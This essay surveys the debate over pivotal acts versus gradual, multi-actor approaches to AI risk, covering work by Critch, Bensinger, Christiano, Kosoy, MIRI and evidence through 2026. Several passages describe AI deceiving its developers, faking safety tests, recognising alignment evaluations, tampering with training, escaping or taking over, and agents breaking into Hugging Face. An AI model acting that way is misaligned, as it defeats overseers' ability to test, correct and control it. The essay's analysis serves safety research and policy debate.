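- An imprecise detector that reacts reluctantly will miss the rogue AI.
- A precise detector that nobody updates requires its designers to have solved a very hard problem for good, without using or testing against newer AI.
- A precise detector that receives updates exposes the people who write the updates to attack.

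The engineer also thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still rely on chemical explosives, so the network might amount to missiles. The engineer then asked what an American system would do about a rogue AI in China or Russia. In Critch's version each country would install its own emitters, which partly answers that question, but he doesn't say what would happen to a country that refused. The objections to monitoring apply however many institutions build the system. They don't undermine Critch's distinction between an act and a process, but his example doesn't show that a process can work without coercion.

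### Whether to keep the option open

Rob Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to dropping pivotal acts. He still expected something fairly local and discrete to be necessary, and he didn't want to rule out options for a problem that already has so few solutions. He thought that plans with many steps and participants can hide the part that is supposed to save the world, which makes flaws harder to spot, and that committees might slow down a promising project until it fails.

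He proposed looking for acts that are less destructive than melting GPUs and that an AGI could more easily be aligned to carry out. In his example, an AGI helps build fast and faithful software emulations of human brains. Thousands of copies of the best thinkers monitor the world's AI projects and intervene against particular ones before they become dangerous. That would avoid mass destruction of property but still leave one group policing all the others.

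Bensinger also distinguished between making a laboratory safer and making the world safer. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator blocked tests for the virus. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may become less likely to destroy the world but make it more likely that somebody else will. Bensinger was mildly sceptical of the first effect and far more worried about the second. In 2022 he wanted the whole field to slow down, but he opposed needlessly delaying a careful project once it was building AGI, because he expected less careful projects to be faster.

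Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, thought this reasoning depended on the assumption that history changes in sudden jumps. His June 2022 post *Continuity Assumptions* distinguishes such jumps from change that is steep but continuous. People who expect jumps divide AIs into weak ones that can't help and strong ones that kill by default, and actions into weak ones and pivotal ones. If abilities grow continuously, there are systems in between, such as an AI that has begun to deceive its developers but is still bad at it. Developers could notice the deception, learn from it and stop training, and more people would take the danger seriously. Kulveit therefore preferred to look for "steering forces", such as commercial incentives and professional culture, which might together change the course of history without any single decisive event.

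Bensinger denied that he assumed jumps in general. He said that AGI is an invention, and inventions start working at particular times. He also expected general intelligence to carry over from one science to another, as it did in humans, who evolved no special brain machinery for chemistry. Another reader asked Kulveit about a harder case, in which a new algorithm goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that developers with good oversight could still halt the training. They might, but rapid continuous progress helps them no more than a jump if it is over before they can respond. Continuity alone also doesn't determine whether an AI becomes useful enough to end the danger before it becomes able to kill everyone.

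Bensinger's best argument needs no particular view of takeoff, the passage from human-level to vastly superhuman AI. Even somebody who thinks there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, he wrote, should not make the subject harder to discuss. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how far this goes. Let *p* be the chance that an act is necessary, *g* the increase in the chance of survival in those worlds if people have prepared for one, and *c* the decrease in the chance of survival in all other worlds because they prepared. Preparing is worthwhile if

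*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose *g* is 0.20. If *p* is 0.10, preparing pays as long as *c* is below 0.02 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.022. If *p* is 0.03, the limit falls to 0.006 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.006. So a plan that costs one percentage point of survival in the worlds that don't need it is worth having in the first case but not in the second. The difference between 10% and 3% is roughly the one between Bensinger's hypothetical sceptic and Kulveit, who gave planned pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution. (Bensinger gave the same odds to pivotal processes.)

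The answer also depends on what "preparing" means. Open discussion among researchers, which Bensinger was mainly defending, probably has a small *c*. The harms Critch describes come mostly from staffing a laboratory to carry out a pivotal act, which would make *c* much larger. He could also reply that *g* may be negative, since he argues that the side effects of intending an act could prevent it from happening. Preparing would then never be worthwhile, however likely it was that humanity needed an act.

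Another commenter argued that a laboratory's initial attitude hardly matters, because an aligned AGI would talk its owners out of a bad unilateral act and into a good one. Rivals can foresee this, so the owners' intentions shouldn't affect the race. Someone replied that a successful process might prevent anyone from building an autonomous AGI until alignment is solved. The commenter agreed that this was possible but thought a crash programme to solve the technical problem had much better odds. The commenter's original argument also assumes that rivals trust the alignment of an AGI that does not exist yet. The rivals Critch describes are afraid partly because they lack that trust, and the distrust, bad hiring and racing he predicts would come long before the AGI could advise its owners.

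### MIRI's turn to an international halt

Yudkowsky himself later campaigned for something close to a pivotal process. In March 2023, an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky responded in *Time* magazine that this was not enough, and called for an international ban on large training runs. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He also wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. This resembles Critch's Idea A, except that Critch had hoped to avoid explosives.

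MIRI followed the same course in its January 2024 strategy update, which made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI one of its main aims. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Later that year, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The ban on research addresses Yudkowsky's complaint in *AGI Ruin* that restraint fails if algorithms keep improving.

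MIRI's change may reflect pessimism about alignment research rather than new hope about governments. In its 2024 update, MIRI judged alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and a laboratory that cannot align an AGI cannot safely use one for a pivotal act either. The change still weakens the case for treating unilateral action as the realistic choice. Wentworth also revised his view slightly. About a year after asking his question about gain-of-function research, he wrote that he should probably lose some credit for it because governments had come marginally closer to stopping AI development, though he still did not expect a ban.

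### Whether incidents have moved outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation accidentally provided the kind of demonstration Critch had in mind when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November, California sued the company, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, *Los Angeles Times*, November 2026).

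Employees of AI companies also asked outsiders for help, much as Critch had hoped. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published the same month as the break-in, they asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters (December 2026) in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

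It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused. Still, governments and employees responded to visible dangers within months, which counts against the view that people don't act on evidence. But their responses fell far short of halting development. The employees asked only for the means to slow it, and California's lawsuit concerns harm already done. All six companies in the December agreement are American, and an auditor or a safety team does not by itself limit how powerful a model a company may train. MIRI's draft would require such limits in both the United States and China, with inspections to enforce them, and by Yudkowsky's estimate they might have to last for decades.

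## Christiano's case that no single act has to be decisive

Paul Christiano rejects the search for a pivotal act, though he shares most of the fears behind it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he grants that powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup that people could hardly resist. He doesn't expect a clear warning that everyone accepts. Even if people agreed about the danger, he thinks the world might respond in a totally unproductive way, and the COVID-19 pandemic made him more pessimistic about this. Agreeing not to build powerful AI would take the kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were obvious and the temptation to cheat was much smaller.

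Christiano thinks AIs will be able to help a great deal before they are able to kill everyone. He does not expect governments to rescue everyone. He describes his disagreements as "mostly stated without argument", so other people have supplied much of the reasoning for and against them.

### Using up the "free energy"

Christiano calls the notion of a pivotal act misguided because aligned AIs could reduce the danger bit by bit. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. Christiano borrows this term from physics to describe opportunities that nobody has taken yet and that a newly capable AI could exploit.

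Ordinary work by well-behaved AIs can leave less for a rogue AI to take, even if no single piece of that work is pivotal. Suppose a rogue AI is running on a few stolen servers and is trying to take over a million more. If it is the first system able to find certain flaws in common software, it can break into those machines very quickly. But if well-behaved AIs of nearly the same ability have spent the previous year finding and repairing such flaws, it can exploit only the ones they missed. Similarly, a rogue AI that plans to rent servers with its earnings from online work will earn little if thousands of honest AIs already do that work cheaply.

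This works best against an AI that has to gain resources before it can do serious harm. It helps less against an AI that can already design a deadly pathogen, since that might take little money or computing power.

### Useful AI before lethal AI

The gradual approach requires useful AIs to arrive before lethal ones. Christiano expects AIs to generate ideas, notice problems with them and suggest changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time they can double it, they will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He expects self-improvement to be gradual too, with AIs doing research and development much as people do and slowly getting better at it. He sees no crucial threshold at which an AI becomes smart enough to improve itself. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting an AI to improve itself extremely fast before it can make superhuman contributions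 to anything else, including alignment.

Some simple arithmetic shows what Christiano gains if he is right. Say that alignment needs *A* years of work at today's pace and that lethal AI is *C* years away at today's pace. If AI multiplies the speed of alignment research by *a* and of other AI research by *c*, alignment comes first when

*A* ÷ *a* < *C* ÷ *c*

If *a* and *c* are equal, they cancel out. With *A* at 10 and *C* at 8, alignment comes too late whether AI makes all research twice as fast or twenty times as fast. It comes first only if *a* is more than 1.25 times *c*. Christiano accepts that AI assistance doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since AIs may fail at alignment just as people do. He concludes only that self-improvement does not by itself hurry humanity into disaster, because it speeds up both kinds of research. But legislatures and treaty negotiators would not necessarily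 work any faster, so they would have less time.

Christiano originally claimed that AIs would probably make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they understood the world much better than people do. He withdrew this claim after a commenter doubted it, but he still thought the AIs' contribution might be large compared with people's.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who later reviewed Christiano's post, doubts that the two speeds will be equal. She argues that formal objectives may be much easier to specify for AI research than for alignment research, which would make training data for AI research easier to produce. In that case *c* would be larger than *a*.

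Kosoy also argues that smooth progress can leave very little time. Christiano had earlier proposed a model in which AI progress speeds up further progress, following the equation d*x*/d*t* = *x*². Its solution, *x* = 1/(*T* − *t*), rises smoothly but becomes infinite at time *T*. Kosoy suggests that AIs designed specifically for self-improvement would follow a second curve of this type, which starts lower and then overtakes the first. To use invented numbers, if ordinary progress follows 1/(10 − *t*) and the new kind follows 1/(5(6 − *t*)), with *t* in years, the curves meet at *t* = 5, where both equal 0.2. Ability stays continuous at that point, but its growth rate rises from 0.04 to 0.2 a year, and the time left before it becomes infinite falls from five years to one.

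MIRI cites historical examples of abrupt progress. According to *The Problem*, its summary of the case for concern, AI took about a year to go from never winning a match against the worst professional Go players to never losing one against the best. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp gains is probably wrong, clearly overconfident, and based on a poor analogy with primate evolution. Go is better evidence than evolution because engineers built the system. But the system could practise against itself millions of times because a computer can tell at once who has won a game of Go, and nobody can score alignment research that way.

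### A laboratory that threatens every state

In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano replies that the same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order. He thinks states would rightly regard that power as a threat to their existence. He also thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world in secret, how effectively governments would respond, and how "toxic" such a plan is.

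In 2021 a reader predicted that the nearest government would arrest such a team and seize its AGI. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to solve this "sociological problem", though it looked much less impossible to him than alignment. He did not expect the owners of the big laboratories or their governments to go along knowingly with any deliberate pivotal act, but he thought they would keep making an AI more powerful until it destroyed the world, as long as this did not look intentional. The reader worried that even if somebody miraculously solved alignment, humanity might still fail because nobody had worked on the politics.

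Christiano argues that people should prefer a pivotal act to ordinary political influence only if they are extremely confident that politics will fail. He doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be so confident. He concedes that a worldwide restriction on powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival by any route. Yudkowsky could answer that his own estimate already treats politics as nearly hopeless, so the comparison partly restates their disagreement. Still, the case for a pivotal act depends heavily on a forecast about governments. MIRI itself has since chosen the political route.

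*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that countries, possibly nuclear-armed ones, might take extreme measures to prevent even an aligned AGI from taking off, simply because it did not share their values. Gradual progress would not remove this fear, since a country whose aligned AIs steadily strengthened its economy and defences would also alarm its rivals. But those rivals would at least have time to bargain, which they would not have if someone had already released nanomachines to melt their chips.

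### Checking a plan nobody could have devised

In point 30 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people could not check an AGI's plan for a pivotal act before carrying it out. The AGI is useful because it knows things people don't, at a minimum that a certain series of actions leads to the world they want. People therefore cannot work out all the results of those actions themselves. If they could, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that field. Elsewhere in the essay, he compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study a correct drawing and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of nature they have never heard of.

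Christiano thinks this is probably wrong, because in nearly every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He also doubts that AIs able to do such research will necessarily be able to fool the people checking it. He expects them to be better at research than at manipulation, because developers will mainly train them for research and give them tools for it. He suggests developers could also search for AIs that raise compelling objections to other AIs' proposals.

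Mathematics is the easiest field in which to check work. AIs proved famous conjectures in 2026, and nobody has to take such a proof on trust if it is written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone who could never have found the proof and doesn't understand it can still rely on it after confirming that the theorem is stated correctly.

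A plan to melt the world's GPUs has no such rules. An engineer might prove that the nanomachines obey their specification, but not that the specification covers every way they could hurt somebody. Their effects would also depend on biology, weather and the reactions of governments, which nobody can state as axioms.

Kosoy raises a similar problem with proposals to divide an AI's work into pieces small enough for people to check, the way Lean checks a proof line by line. People usually reason by running experiments, building models to explain the results and then using those models. A reader may have to learn a new way of thinking to follow a sufficiently complex argument, and Kosoy believes nobody can learn one from a small piece of the argument.

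Even if people could eventually understand the plan, they might not have time. A commenter on lc's 2026 reassessment of *AGI Ruin* thought it might take months or years to study a design for chip-melting nanomachines well enough to be sure that they would spare humans and the AGI's off switch. Checking a design could be far easier than inventing one and still take too long if rivals are only two years behind.

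Christiano accepts part of this. His post ends with a list of difficulties in alignment, including that an AI might tamper with sensors in ways people could not recognise even after examining its proposed actions for a very long time, and that some bad actions have no detectable effects for many years. His optimism about checking is therefore more convincing for research than for vast plans, since people can test a security patch or a method for detecting deception before they depend on it. If the gradual approach works, nobody has to approve a plan for nanomachines.

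Yudkowsky also objects that a method that passes its tests on weak AIs may fail on dangerous ones. In reply to Kosoy's review, he wrote that nobody can solve alignment by adjusting AIs too weak to be dangerous and hoping that their good behaviour carries over. He did not think theory alone would work either, and wanted humanity to "back off and augment" its own intelligence first.

### Whether the defence can keep up

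Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, was pessimistic about the hope that good AIs will restrain bad ones in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (October 2022). He argued that destroying things is often easier than protecting them. He also argued that the people in charge of well-behaved AGIs would hesitate to let them do anything illegal or drastic, while an out-of-control AGI would do such things without hesitation.

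*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* takes the legal problem further, arguing that companies running defensive AIs have to obey the law, so their AIs could not break it to stop a rogue. The public backlash might be so great that an AI could not break the law even slightly without taking over the world. Defence would then require the power that Christiano wants to avoid. Governments could change the law to allow more, but they would have to do so in time.

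*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also offers some support for Christiano's view. It lists reasons why a misaligned AI might attack while it is still too weak to have a good chance of winning. For example, the AI might expect its developers to shut it down soon, or it might overestimate its chances. An early attack could do great damage, but people might survive and learn from it.

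Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", which she thinks is full of assumptions and likely to start unproductive political arguments. She prefers "AI defense system", meaning a defense against unaligned AI. That term leaves open whether the system is one powerful machine or thousands of weaker ones, and whether it acts once or operates for decades. But she keeps part of Yudkowsky's argument, because somebody still has to align an AI that is capable enough for the job. Many modest AIs could do that job together if Christiano's free-energy argument holds, though Byrnes's objections give reason to think they might not be allowed to.

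### Predictions and evidence up to December 2026

In April 2026, lc concluded that four years of progress had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected developers to train early powerful AIs on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, where the AIs would at first work alongside many people. Lc thought this described the AIs of 2026 well. Companies were already using them heavily in AI research, and the sharp gain in ability that Yudkowsky expected had not happened.

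One commenter was not surprised by its absence, because people still had to direct the work and AIs could not yet evaluate themselves over long periods. Another pointed out that danger can arrive suddenly even if ability grows steadily. A series of models might each seem harmless until one, only slightly better than the last, can fake its safety tests, tamper with future training and escape. Lc's evidence fits Christiano's view of how AI develops, but it can't rule out a sudden change at a level of ability that no AI had yet reached.

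Christiano may also have become less confident in a slow takeoff. A commenter on lc's post who had spoken to him a few days earlier reported that he now gave it only a 40% chance. He defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards.

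By autumn 2026, AIs were doing a good deal of AI research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI published further results in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of tasks of that length without help in October, up from 13% in March.

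METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published several estimates. One of them, Thomas Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), uses Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. It argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers could do.

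Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February of that year, roughly seven times faster. The change looks rather like the bend where Kosoy's two curves meet.

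The recent acceleration in AI progress may have ordinary causes, which people who credit AI assistance have not yet excluded. The pseudonymous gw (2026) wrote in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), another pseudonymous writer made a related argument about Anthropic. On a general index of AI ability, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason. Anthropic's progress also doubled in speed in late 2025, but may have done so only because the company adopted large-scale training in reasoning later.

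Nearly all of this evidence concerns capabilities. OpenAI's September figures combine alignment work with all its other research, and the outputs it measured in November were lines of code, experiments and an index of ability. Pretraining loss reveals even less about alignment because, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the later stage of training, in which developers teach models to be honest and harmless. The reports suggest that *c* in the inequality has grown, but they contain no estimate of *a*.

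The discussion of lc's post contains a little evidence about *a*. A commenter claimed that automated safety research had produced stronger published results than automated capabilities research, partly because safety experiments need less computing power, so AIs can make more attempts. The commenter's examples included a system that discovered better methods of attacking language models, which researchers can use to find the models' weaknesses, and an automated researcher working on how weak AIs could supervise stronger ones. The reply was that these were not central examples of the work needed to align a superintelligence. Oliver Habryka thought AIs were still really bad at conceptual research, whereas lc expected training to improve them at narrower jobs such as reviewing other models' behaviour for signs of cheating.

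AI progress can also make alignment work harder. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 ability tests, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model that recognises an alignment test could behave well only during the test, which would weaken the experimental feedback that Christiano's approach depends on. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher will also do alignment research, but warned in September that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".
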